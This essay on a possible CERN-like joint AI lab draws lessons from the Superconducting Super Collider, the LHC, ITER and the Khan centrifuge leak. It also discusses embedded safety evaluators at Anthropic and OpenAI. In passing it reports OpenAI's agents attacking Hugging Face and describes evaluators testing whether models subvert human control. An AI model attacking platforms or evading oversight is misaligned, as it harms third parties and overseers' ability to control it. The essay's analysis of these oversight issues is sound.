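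In late 1989 American physicists learned that they needed about $2 billion more to reduce the risks in the Super Collider's design. Panofsky proposed lowering the energy to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars, but nearly everyone else insisted on 40. They said they wanted to be sure of finding the Higgs boson, or whatever else gives elementary particles their mass. Llewellyn Smith said Europeans suspected the Americans of choosing an energy CERN couldn't reach, though he didn't know whether they were right. The LHC found the Higgs in 2012 while running at only about half its designed energy, so with hindsight the Super Collider was far bigger than its main goal required.

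CERN was under pressure too, and Llewellyn Smith agreed that the American proposal had pushed Europeans to make definite plans for the LHC. The joint lab and the national programme each spurred the other on, even though their governments were allies and neither side expected a military advantage.

### From the Super Collider to the LHC

Congress cancelled the Super Collider in October 1993, after the United States had spent about $2 billion on it and the estimated cost had risen to nearly $11 billion. *Looking Back* (1993), an American Institute of Physics appraisal written that month, blames the rising cost, the federal deficit, poor management and the lack of foreign money, among other causes. In the House of Representatives, 81 of the 113 new members who voted opposed the collider. *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011) adds that the end of the Cold War had removed national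 prestige as a motive for such projects.

AIP's list doesn't include competition from CERN for money or staff, but the LHC did give the SSC's opponents an alternative. The Congressional Budget Office's *Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (October 1988) listed joining CERN's project among Congress's options, and opponents asked why American physicists didn't do that and save taxpayers billions.

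The goal of American leadership also made it hard to find partners, because other countries would have had to pay for a junior role. In early 1993 the energy secretary wanted President Clinton to send a letter asking Japan for $1 billion. The National Security Council objected that the letter might suggest Clinton cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia, and he never sent one.

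| | Super Collider | LHC |
|---|---|---|
| Designed collision energy | 40 TeV | 14 TeV |
| Length of ring | 87 km | 27 km |
| Early cost estimate | $4.4 billion (1987) | $2.3 billion (1996) |
| Later cost | Nearly $11 billion (1993 estimate) | About $10 billion, with labour and contributions in kind |
| American contribution | About $2 billion before cancellation | $531 million |

CERN was also short of money. Its council would not approve the LHC until non-members, including Japan, Russia, China, India and Canada, had promised contributions. The United States joined after the cancellation to keep a place in the field. It contributed $531 million for accelerator components and particle detectors, according to AIP's *U.S. Contribution to LHC* (2008). This was about a twentieth of the total cost, but it helped CERN build the full machine in one stage instead of two.

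American resources moved to CERN only after Congress cancelled the country's own accelerator, the Super Collider. Before then, CERN's plans had been a reason to make the Super Collider bigger. By February 1994, Physics Today reported, some politicians in Washington had concluded that countries should build such projects together.

The LHC survived its own cost overruns partly because of how CERN's members pay for it. The Super Collider needed a new vote in Congress every year, and its director had to testify about its failings. At CERN, a council of member governments handles such problems and usually decides by consensus, so no single parliament can easily stop a project. A joint AI lab with the same protection could outlast changes of government that would end a national programme, but it would also be harder for its members to shut down if it became dangerous.

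### What the comparison can't show

CERN published its results, and American physicists could use them and work there. Losing to Europe hurt American prestige but didn't put American cities at risk. Belfield argues that the CERN analogy fails here because frontier AI has military uses and rivals would try to steal it. A country shut out of a leading AI lab would have much more to fear than the United States did in 1983, so it would probably react more strongly. It would also find it harder to join the winner, as the United States did after 1993. Belfield's proposed partnership would exclude China for security reasons.

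Accelerators also became so expensive that governments had little choice but to share them. In 1985, according to Physics Today, Keyworth told Congress that there would not be two machines like the Super Collider. Belfield thinks the same could happen with AI. He estimates that a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of advanced chips and hundreds of billions of dollars. But the largest American technology companies already spend on that scale, and they are still competing. Computing power is also easier to divide than a collider, because half a cluster can still train a smaller model.

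CERN also had no private competitors. Discoveries such as the W boson had no commercial value, so governments paid for nearly all the accelerators and could vote to move the money. When Congress cancelled the Super Collider, no company took it over. Most of the money for frontier AI, however, comes from companies such as Microsoft that expect to profit from it, and a government would not gain control of their budgets by joining a joint lab. It could restrict who buys the newest chips, as in Belfield's fourth phase, but until it did, the companies could keep spending.

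## Whether a shared lab's safety norms reach national labs

Even if companies keep spending, a joint lab could make the race less dangerous by changing how they work. Supporters expect national labs to adopt its safety practices. Under a coexistence design, the joint lab can't give them orders, so a national lab will adopt a practice only if it gains something or its own government insists. A national lab might gain a free safety method, evidence that careful labs can compete, experienced staff, shared tests, or access to the joint lab's models.

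### When labs use a free safety method

Safety research benefits everyone, including companies that don't pay for it, so companies tend to do too little of it. Chatham House lists some of what a CERN for AI could supply: benchmarks for a model's robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for finding harmful bias. If the joint lab published these, precautions would become cheaper for every national lab.

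Suppose a precaution, such as searching a new model for hidden misbehaviour, delays release by four weeks. A lab expects the search to save it $60 million in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, so it will run the search only if each week of delay costs less than $15 million. If the joint lab then publishes a way to do the same search in one week, that limit rises to $60 million. The table shows how three labs respond.

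| Cost of a week's delay | Search takes four weeks | Search takes one week | Change in release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Runs it | Runs it | Three weeks earlier |
| $30 million | Skips it | Runs it | One week later |
| $80 million | Skips it | Skips it | None |

Only the second lab becomes more careful. The third, which is under the most pressure, would need a search that took about five days.

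The first lab was already careful and now has three weeks to spare. It could use them for another check, but each week of delay still costs it $10 million. If a three-week check is worth $25 million to the lab, it is still not worth the $30 million cost, so the lab releases its model earlier. It would run the second check only if, for example, a law or company policy reserved four weeks for safety work before each release.

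The first lab's earlier release could also increase the pressure on the second. If a week's delay now cost the second lab more than $60 million, it would drop the search it had just adopted. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a similar effect, in which faster racing cancels part of the gain from better safety research.

### Example, staff and common tests

A joint lab that took every precaution and still kept pace would show its rivals that caution is less of a disadvantage than they fear. But a company under pressure from investors might reply that a publicly funded lab can afford to lose customers. An example from a competitor is harder to dismiss. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief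 executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising the same. OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the company needed to repair its reputation. The programme it announced in November gave evaluators much less access than he had promised. One lab's good practice can therefore influence another within weeks, but the second lab may adopt a weaker version.

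Researchers who move between labs could bring safety practices with them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests dual appointments or advisory roles for company staff, to avoid taking safety researchers away from the frontier labs, where they understand the systems best. A national lab would learn about new methods early without losing its staff. A researcher with a second job at the joint lab might also be more willing to object to a rushed release, though managers could still overrule the objection. But such movement makes independent testing harder, because someone who expects to work for a company may hesitate to criticise it. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods for this reason. Dual appointments therefore suit people who develop safety methods better than people who judge whether a lab is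 following them.

Common tests have already spread without a joint lab. The American and British government safety institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They tested its biological, cyber and software abilities and its safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, said that designing such tests involves so many choices that no single team can explore every useful idea. A lab that exchanges tests learns about failures its own staff would have missed.

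*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists further ways for labs to cooperate, including reporting incidents to one another, sharing computing power for safety work and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead argues that fear of American antitrust law may deter labs from cooperating even where that fear is mistaken. A joint lab might help if each company could send it tests and incident reports separately. An agreement to pause would be harder to protect from an antitrust challenge, since competition authorities may see it as a deal to restrict output.

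Voluntary tests appeal most to labs that expect to pass, because a good result reassures customers and regulators. The tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a model's final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

### Safety-only labs and frontier labs

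A joint lab with excellent models could offer them only to countries that accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI, as Ho and colleagues suggested in 2023. The offer would appeal to a country whose own labs were behind, but the leading national lab would gain little from a model worse than its own. A joint lab formed without the leading countries would therefore have the least influence over the leading labs, whose behaviour matters most.

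A lab that did only safety research would have no frontier model to offer. It could offer computing time, but withholding its safety methods to punish a lab would be self-defeating, because the excluded lab would become more dangerous. Ho and colleagues recommend publishing safety findings for everyone and attracting members with cheap licences for commercially valuable inventions.

| Route | What a national lab under pressure gains | Safety-only lab | Frontier lab |
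|---|---|---|---|
| Free methods | Less delay from each precaution | Its main work | Must share staff and chips with model building |
| Example | Evidence that caution is affordable | Can't provide it | Can provide it if it keeps pace |
| Staff | Early knowledge of new methods | Can share researchers | Competes for researchers |
| Common tests | Warning of failures and a result to show customers | Can act as a neutral tester | Would test its competitors |
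| Access to models | A better model than its own | Has none | Persuasive only if its models lead |

A frontier lab looks stronger because it can use all five routes and has its own models to study. But it would be a competitor, so companies would be reluctant to show it their models. A safety-only lab would be less of a commercial threat but would depend on what companies choose to tell it. Chatham House warns that findings would reach such a lab late, and that working behind the frontier might put off good researchers.

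How much access researchers need depends on what they are studying. Ho and colleagues say researchers can develop many tests using the same kind of remote access that paying customers have. Studying a model's internal workings requires its weights, though the model may not have to be the newest one. Finding out whether a company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model during training requires access to the company itself.

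### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Ho and colleagues doubted in 2023 that companies would give a safety project enough access, because visiting researchers might copy a model's weights, use its outputs to imitate it or learn how to build it. Since then, several companies have given outsiders considerable access without a joint lab. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR study their most capable internal models.

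Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team of six METR researchers now had employee-like access. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their publications, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as details of its model designs.

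OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. It admits METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit in which OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and bars publication of results about models it uses only internally. Transluce says this access is not comparable to employee-like access.

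Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

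Even at Anthropic, the evaluators could pass on only part of what they learned. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in a letter of 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

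A few evaluators now have better access, but governments and rival labs still have to take much of what those evaluators find on trust. METR already does part of what a safety-only joint lab would do, since it works inside several competing companies and can compare their practices. But it works there with the companies' consent, and none of these access arrangements covers a Chinese developer.

Chatham House argues that a CERN for AI might be uniquely able to broker access. As an intergovernmental organisation, it would have legal privileges and immunities, and direct government funding would help protect it from political pressure. It could also pass confidential findings to its member governments, which is roughly what Byrne wants for his committee.

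Anthropic's reason for refusing Byrne would apply even more strongly to a lab whose members had their own competing AI companies. Anthropic would have to trust every member government, and it would probably share least with a joint lab that was training a rival model. Chatham House itself doubts that voluntary promises of access will mean much without regulation, and points to aerospace, where companies must share information to meet safety requirements. A treaty could create the broker, but national laws would have to require companies to use it.

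### Whether enforcement is the real bottleneck

Some campaigners for an AI treaty see a CERN for AI as a distraction. They argue that governments already know enough to prohibit the most dangerous practices but lack the will to enforce a prohibition. They think a politically realistic lab would be a new developer trying to catch up, which would do little for safety. In their view, a lab that came with a pause and merged the leading companies would help, but it is unrealistic because those companies would refuse.

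Some campaigners would prefer governments to agree on "red lines", limits that no developer may cross, and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes. Segerie (2026), who initiated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, says 12 Nobel laureates support it. The campaigners note that the European Union passed its AI Act before anyone had defined every technical threshold. The treaty that protects the ozone layer also began with a general agreement, and governments tightened the controls later.

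The usual reply is that regulators can't enforce a limit they can't measure. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues treat making frontier AI safe as an unsolved scientific problem, so regulation alone would not be enough. A recent disagreement over Anthropic's early warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate AI research supports their view. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. METR had extensive private data, and an inspector with less would have struggled to prove a violation.

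Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. To enforce it, a regulator would need to know how much of a lab's progress comes from its AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before and that AI caused most of the speedup, but METR was very uncertain about AI's share. Measuring that share better would be a natural task for a safety-only joint lab.

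The campaigners' objection still holds for many rules. A regulator needs no new science to make labs report incidents, admit inspectors or protect employees who speak up. And if the missing science is mainly about measurement, governments could pay METR or their own institutes to do it. The objection also applies to a catch-up lab, which would spend most of its money on training models. It is weaker against a modest testing lab that governments set up alongside a treaty, because the tests would make the treaty easier to enforce.

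A good inspection can reveal a violation, but other states must still be willing to act on it. A Lawfare analysis of proposals for an "IAEA for AI" looks at how the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart handled challenges in Iran, Syria and Russia, and warns that an AI agency would have to deal with the same problems.

### A rule that would make the norms bind

The third lab in the worked example shows how research and enforcement support each other. Delay costs it $80 million a week, so it skips even a one-week search unless the expected penalty exceeds $20 million. If the search still took four weeks, the expected penalty would have to exceed $260 million. If regulators caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $40 million for the one-week search and $520 million for the four-week search. Legislators are much more likely to pass the smaller fine, and to keep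 it in force when a company says that a foreign rival is close behind.

A rule based on this example would require every national lab to run the common tests and reserve a fixed period for safety work, so that labs used faster methods to run more checks instead of releasing earlier. The rule would have to cover training and internal use as well as public release. Outside evaluators would need the right to publish their conclusions and to show the redacted evidence to a regulator in confidence.

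States could put pressure on countries that refused to adopt the rule. Ho and colleagues point out that countries refuse flights from places without certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization, and suggest that they could refuse AI products from uncertified countries in the same way. An American company would then have to follow the rule to keep its European customers. But this pressure would not affect models that a company used only for its own research or built for the armed forces.

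In a project funded by the Future of Life Institute, Belfield proposed a stronger penalty, under which only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could import enough chips to build large clusters. His plan also included a CERN for AI that would centralise frontier training, but governments could apply the same condition while national labs continued. It would work best on countries that depend on imported chips. The United States could not credibly threaten its own labs with it, and China, which already can't buy the best American chips, would want a firm promise that it could buy them if it complied. These two countries matter most to the race, and both would need domestic law to apply the rule. Each government would also want evidence that the other was enforcing it.

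A safety-only joint lab could help supply that evidence by running the same tests in both countries. If the joint lab also trained frontier models, governments would do better to give the testing to a separate body, because the lab would otherwise be judging its competitors and learning their secrets.

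## Leakage of capability to members: ITER and uranium enrichment

Secrets can also leak from a joint lab, and critics of running one alongside national labs fear that leaks would strengthen national programmes. Whether they would also speed up the race depends on what leaks and how far behind the recipient was.

### What can leave a joint lab

Model weights are the easiest thing to use, because a national lab with a copy and enough chips can run the model immediately and have it help write code for the next one. But the weights don't show how the joint lab produced them. Training methods, such as ways of preparing data or rewarding good answers, take longer to apply but help with every later model. Staff experience is harder to copy because much of it is unwritten, such as knowing which early problems will ruin a training run. Researchers take that experience home when their contracts end.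 Knowledge of how the joint lab guards its weights and watches its AI agents could help a national lab protect its own models, or help a spy break into the joint lab.

If members agree to share any of this, each knows roughly what the others have, and the founding treaty can set conditions. Theft helps only the thief, and the victims may not find out for years. Staff experience falls between agreed sharing and theft, because returning scientists keep what they learned even if a treaty forbids them to take documents.

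### How leakage makes the contest closer

A member that expects to learn whatever the joint lab learns has less reason to fear exclusion. But leakage also helps weaker labs compete. In the contest model with two labs and a prize worth 100, total effort equals 100 divided by the sum of the labs' unit costs. If the leader's unit cost is 1 and the follower's is 2, total effort is 33.3. If leaked know-how lowers the follower's unit cost to 1, total effort rises to 50.

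| Follower's unit cost | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Total effort | Total money spent | Leader's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 25 | 37.5 | 56.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 1.5 | 24 | 16 | 40 | 48 | 36 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

When the follower's cost falls from 2 to 1, effort rises by half but spending rises by only an eighth, because the follower gets more for its money. Anyone who judged the race by national budgets would miss most of the change. The leader's expected profit falls by 19.4 and the follower's rises by 13.9, so the follower's gain is too small to compensate the leader fully. A leading country would therefore need some other reason to join a lab that leaked this much.

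Leaked weights can have the opposite effect if they give the loser much of what the winner has. If the loser keeps a share s of the prize, two equal labs put in 50(1 − s) between them, which is below 33.3 when s is more than one-third. Leakage that completely closed the gap between the labs could therefore still calm the contest if it left the loser with over a third of the prize. Leaked weights are more likely than leaked methods to leave the loser with that much, though a model that can automate AI research would also lower the follower's costs.

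The table assumes that each lab knows the other's costs. If the leader didn't know about a theft, it would keep its effort at 22.2 while the follower raised its own to 24.9. Total effort would reach 47.1 before the leader reacted.

### What research joint ventures predict

Economists have studied a related problem in companies that do research together. In 1988 Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin modelled two firms that sell the same product and pay for research to lower their production costs. Each firm gets a share β of its rival's results for free. If firm 1 does x₁ of research and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's unit cost falls by x₁ + βx₂.

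The firms always compete for customers, but they may choose their research budgets separately or together. Each firm's research is then:

Separately: x = (2 − β)D / (k − (2 − β)(1 + β))

Together: x = (1 + β)D / (k − (1 + β)²)

D is the difference between the highest price any customer would pay and the firms' initial unit cost. The constant k is larger when research is more expensive or when the price falls faster as the firms sell more. The table uses k = 9 and sets research by separate firms without spillovers at 100.

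| Share of results that spills over | Firms choose separately | Firms choose together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 44 |
| Half | 78 | 78 |
| All | 50 | 140 |

A firm deciding alone does less research as spillovers grow, because more of its money helps a competitor. Firms deciding together count that help as a benefit, so they do more research than they would separately when the spillover rate β is above 0.5.

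This seems to favour a joint lab, because if national discoveries spread to other members anyway, each government has less reason to pay for research alone and more reason to pay for it jointly. But firms in the model can't choose which results spill over, whereas under a coexistence design a member could do its most promising work in a national lab and send the joint lab the rest. Much less would then spill over from the national lab than from the joint one, so the member would still have good reason to fund its national programme.

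The contest model describes competition after know-how has leaked and strengthened the follower, while D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model describes how firms behave when they expect future results to leak. A joint AI lab could have both effects, first helping weaker members catch up and then making all members less willing to pay for research that others will get.

### How ITER's members share knowledge

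ITER is the closest thing to a joint lab run by rivals in advanced technology. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They are building a tokamak in southern France, a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. The project is meant to show that fusion can work as a source of power. Each member remains free to run its own fusion programme.

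The members signed the ITER Agreement in November 2006. The text, published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), has different rules for new and existing knowledge:

- A member owns what it invents while working on ITER, but it must give the others a free and irrevocable licence for publicly funded fusion research.
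- For commercial fusion, it must offer the other members a licence on terms at least as good as those it offers anyone else.
- Inventions by ITER's own staff belong to the ITER Organization, which runs the project and licenses them to all members under similar rules.
- A member keeps ownership of what it knew before or developed elsewhere. If it builds a patented idea of this kind into an essential ITER component, the others get a free licence for public research.
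- Trade secrets and unpublished know-how are exempt from that free licence. The ITER Organization may use them to build and run the machine, but other members can only expect the owner's "best efforts" to sell them a licence or the finished part.

*The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a shared database where members and their contractors declare inventions so that others can ask for licences. Specialists from each member have met every year since 2009 to manage the system. ITER staff contracts last up to five years, so people also take their experience home.

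The exemption for trade secrets matters most for AI because a national lab's most valuable knowledge would be its unpublished training methods. Under ITER's rules, the lab could withhold these from rivals even while supplying a component that depended on them. Members accepted generous terms for sharing other knowledge partly because a fusion reactor offers little direct military advantage. The agreement restricts shared knowledge to peaceful uses and doesn't require members to break their own export controls. Under the same terms, a government that considered AI methods a military secret could cite its export controls and share almost nothing.

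ITER's licences also remain in force after a member leaves. Any member except the EU, the host, may leave after ten years but still owes its full contribution to construction. The agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. Russia remains in the project despite EU sanctions, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the EU's continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology as a dilemma. A joint AI lab could likewise train scientists from a country that its other members later consider an enemy.

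### Building industry in every member

ITER's members contribute mostly components instead of cash. Nuclear Engineering International puts Europe's share of construction at 45.6 percent and each other member's at 9.1 percent, with nine-tenths of the total arriving as finished parts, systems or buildings. This lets governments spend most of their contribution at home, and it requires each member's companies to learn to make parts that nobody has made before.

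Magnets are the best-documented example. The largest need superconducting wire made from niobium and tin, and before ITER the world produced about 15 tonnes of it a year. ITER's director-general, Barabaschi (2025), reports in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* that nine suppliers, spread across every member except India, made almost 700 tonnes in about eight years, peaking at 100 tonnes a year. Europe and Japan then built the 19 D-shaped coils that surround the plasma, including a spare, while the United States made the central magnet. Russia and China each built one of the large ring-shaped coils, and China also made 18 smaller correction coils.

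One member may also handle parts made by the others. Japan, Russia and Europe are making parts for the divertor, the component that takes the most intense heat. All of these parts go to China, where a consortium led by the Southwestern Institute of Physics (SWIP) assembles and tests them. *Introduction of Fusion Research Activities at SWIP*, a set of slides (Zhong, 2026), lists the institute's ITER projects alongside its own tokamak, HL-3.

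This arrangement is slow and expensive. In 2024 ITER's managers replaced a 2016 schedule that they had known for years they could not meet. The ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) attributes the delay to the pandemic, quality problems, optimistic planning and the difficulty of making entirely new components.

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, as a brief test | 2034, with a more complete machine |
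| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for power plants | 2035 | 2039 |

Barabaschi said the delay would cost an extra €5 billion, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. Nobody can give a reliable total, because each member pays for its own components in its own way. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that auditors estimated in October 2025 that Europe's cost alone had risen by €4.2 billion, to €25.8 billion. Europe pays less than half of the construction cost, so the two estimates of the increase seem to measure different things.

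Progress has improved since then. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of the machine's nine main sections almost six months early. They added the seventh in late November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). But Barabaschi still calls ITER's cost a disappointment and says organisational complexity and politics, including the international partnership itself, contributed substantially to the overruns.

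### National fusion programmes beside ITER

China may burn deuterium and tritium, the fuel planned for fusion power plants, long before ITER does. Its BEST tokamak in Hefei, which will use this fuel, is due for completion by the end of 2027, according to the Hefei Institutes of Physical Science (2025), a research centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. ITER's experiments with the fuel are 13 years away. BEST's builders hope it will be the first fusion machine to generate electricity. Nuclear Engineering International gives BEST's target as five times more energy than it consumes, while ITER is aiming for ten times the power used to heat its plasma.

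Xinhua's *Chinese artificial sun sets new record in milestone step toward fusion power* (2025) notes that the Institute of Plasma Physics in Hefei leads China's ITER work. The institute is also building BEST, so the engineers who filled ITER's orders could apply what they learned without changing employers. The Chinese paper *Progress of ITER procurement in China* credits the ITER work with putting China in the lead in making the project's components and with advancing Chinese fusion research. Its authors had an obvious interest in showing that China's contribution was worthwhile, but they were also describing the purpose of building components at home.

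However, China was already capable in fusion research when it joined ITER. EAST, an earlier superconducting tokamak in Hefei, began operating in 2006, the year the members signed the agreement. Sixth Tone describes EAST as a test site for ITER, so knowledge also went from China's national programme to the joint project. Sixth Tone also presents BEST as part of a wider increase in Chinese spending on large science projects since 2018, including space exploration, particle physics and quantum technology.

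A magnet completed in Hefei shows how hard it is to separate these causes. The institute's director, Song Yuntao, told Nuclear Engineering International that it was the world's heaviest superconducting coil and used only Chinese products. Sixteen such coils will form a ring around the plasma in a future machine. Europe and Japan made all of ITER's coils of that type, so China didn't learn to build one by filling an ITER order. But China made some of the wire for those coils, and ITER's free research licences cover inventions that Europe and Japan made during their work. Chinese engineers also gained experience from EAST. ITER probably helped China make better magnets sooner, but the evidence doesn't show that China would have lacked BEST without ITER.

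Private fusion companies owe less to ITER. Barabaschi attributes the surge in private investment partly to concern about climate change. Many companies also plan smaller machines with stronger magnets, using superconductors that were not available in quantity when ITER's designers chose theirs. In 2021 the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested such a magnet at 20 tesla, compared with a peak field of 11.8 tesla in ITER's D-shaped coils. ITER now tries to help private companies directly. At its June 2026 meeting, its governing council welcomed the transfer of knowledge to them, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026).

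Even ITER's hosts now have their own fusion plans. World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026) reports that France announced a ten-year fusion strategy in November 2026, during a ministerial visit to the ITER site. On 2 December the EU followed with a plan to be the first to bring fusion to market. The European Commission's *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026) describes an accelerating global race and proposes two new facilities to be developed alongside ITER. The strategy, quoted in World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026), presents EU leadership in ITER as something to build on.

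ITER membership has therefore not crowded out national fusion programmes, and it has spread some of the skills they need. That fits the contest model's prediction that leakage strengthens competitors. But private money and new magnets would probably have started a commercial race anyway, and ITER was too slow to give its members a reason to wait for it. A joint AI lab built from national contributions could also be too slow, and its members could overtake it sooner. If its committees took two years to agree on a training run, members would take home what they had learned and overtake it.

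### How Khan copied Urenco's centrifuges

Uranium enrichment is a closer match for AI's dangers. A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter atoms, which sustain a chain reaction, separate from the heavier ones. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or material for nuclear bombs. Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom established the enrichment company Urenco under the Treaty of Almelo, and the three governments have been responsible for protecting its technology, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

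The leak came through FDO, an Amsterdam engineering contractor for Urenco's Dutch partner. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan joined FDO in May 1972 and within a week had visited the partner's advanced enrichment plant in Almelo, according to a Carnegie Endowment timeline (2005). He stayed at FDO until December 1975 and then took secret centrifuge blueprints out of the country, according to Expatica, a news site for foreigners living in Europe. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was later overturned.

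Dutch officials told the public much less than they knew. The public version of a government report considered it plausible that Pakistan had obtained centrifuge knowledge through Khan, but could not prove that he had deliberately taken secrets, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*. A secret 1979 version concluded that Khan could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges, probably including an advanced model called the 4M. The government kept this from parliament until the radio programme Argos obtained a copy in 2005 (Kernenergie in Nederland, 2005). A member of a joint AI lab whose own contractor caused a leak would have the same reason to play it down, which would slow its partners' response.

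Khan's designs also spread beyond Pakistan. In 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993, according to Kernenergie in Nederland. Diplomats told the Los Angeles Times that equipment inspectors saw in Libya was clearly based on Dutch and German Urenco designs (*Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*). None of the three buyers belonged to Urenco. In the contest model, a leak like this can lower an outsider's costs enough for it to enter and raise total effort. Pakistan's rival was India, though, so the leak to Pakistan intensified a race that Urenco's owners were not in.

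The Almelo governments later tightened protection of Urenco's secrets, and the centrifuge business found a way to sell the machines without sharing the design. Enrichment plants in France and the United States use Urenco-type centrifuges as "black boxes", which their operators can run but not open. A joint AI lab could do the equivalent by letting members send requests to a model over a network while keeping the weights in a guarded data centre. Contractors would remain a weak point. ITER's main magnet conductors alone involved 13 suppliers for cabling and jacketing and more than 30 subcontractors, and an AI lab that divided its work in the same way would have to secure every contractor.

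### How quickly a copy becomes useful

Centrifuge blueprints took years to put to use. Pakistan worked for about a decade on the first Urenco design that Khan copied, then switched to another around 1985, according to Western officials cited by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2006). Each machine needs special metals and extremely precise bearings, which few companies can make. In 2001, about 25 years after the designs left the Netherlands, a Dutch businessman exported bearing parts that the same officials believed were for Khan's customers.

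Libya's experience was similar. It received parts for at least 220 simple centrifuges and ordered parts for 10,000 advanced ones, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. The programme was still in its early stages when Libya abandoned it in late 2003. Export controls on components could therefore slow countries that already had the designs.

Model weights spread much faster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy it in about 13 minutes, and two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each have enough memory to run it. A lab could gain time by limiting how fast data can leave the building. At 10 megabits per second, copying the model would take nine days, which might be long enough for guards to notice.

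The thief would still need chips to run the stolen model. Two servers could be enough to help a small team of hackers, but a country that wanted millions of copies to do research or serve its economy would need large data centres. Export controls on chips could therefore limit the damage from stolen weights, as controls on bearings and special steel did for stolen centrifuge designs. Chip controls would work less well against a member such as the United States or China, which already has many chips.

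A stolen AI model also loses its competitive value faster than a stolen centrifuge design. Iran and Libya could still use centrifuge designs from the 1970s decades later, because the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb had not changed. An AI model falls behind as soon as competitors release better ones, though it remains just as capable of helping with a cyberattack. Stealing weights once would therefore give a national lab a temporary boost, while a lab that learned the joint lab's training methods could keep producing competitive models. In an intelligence explosion, however, a single stolen model might do enough research to keep its new owner level with the leader.

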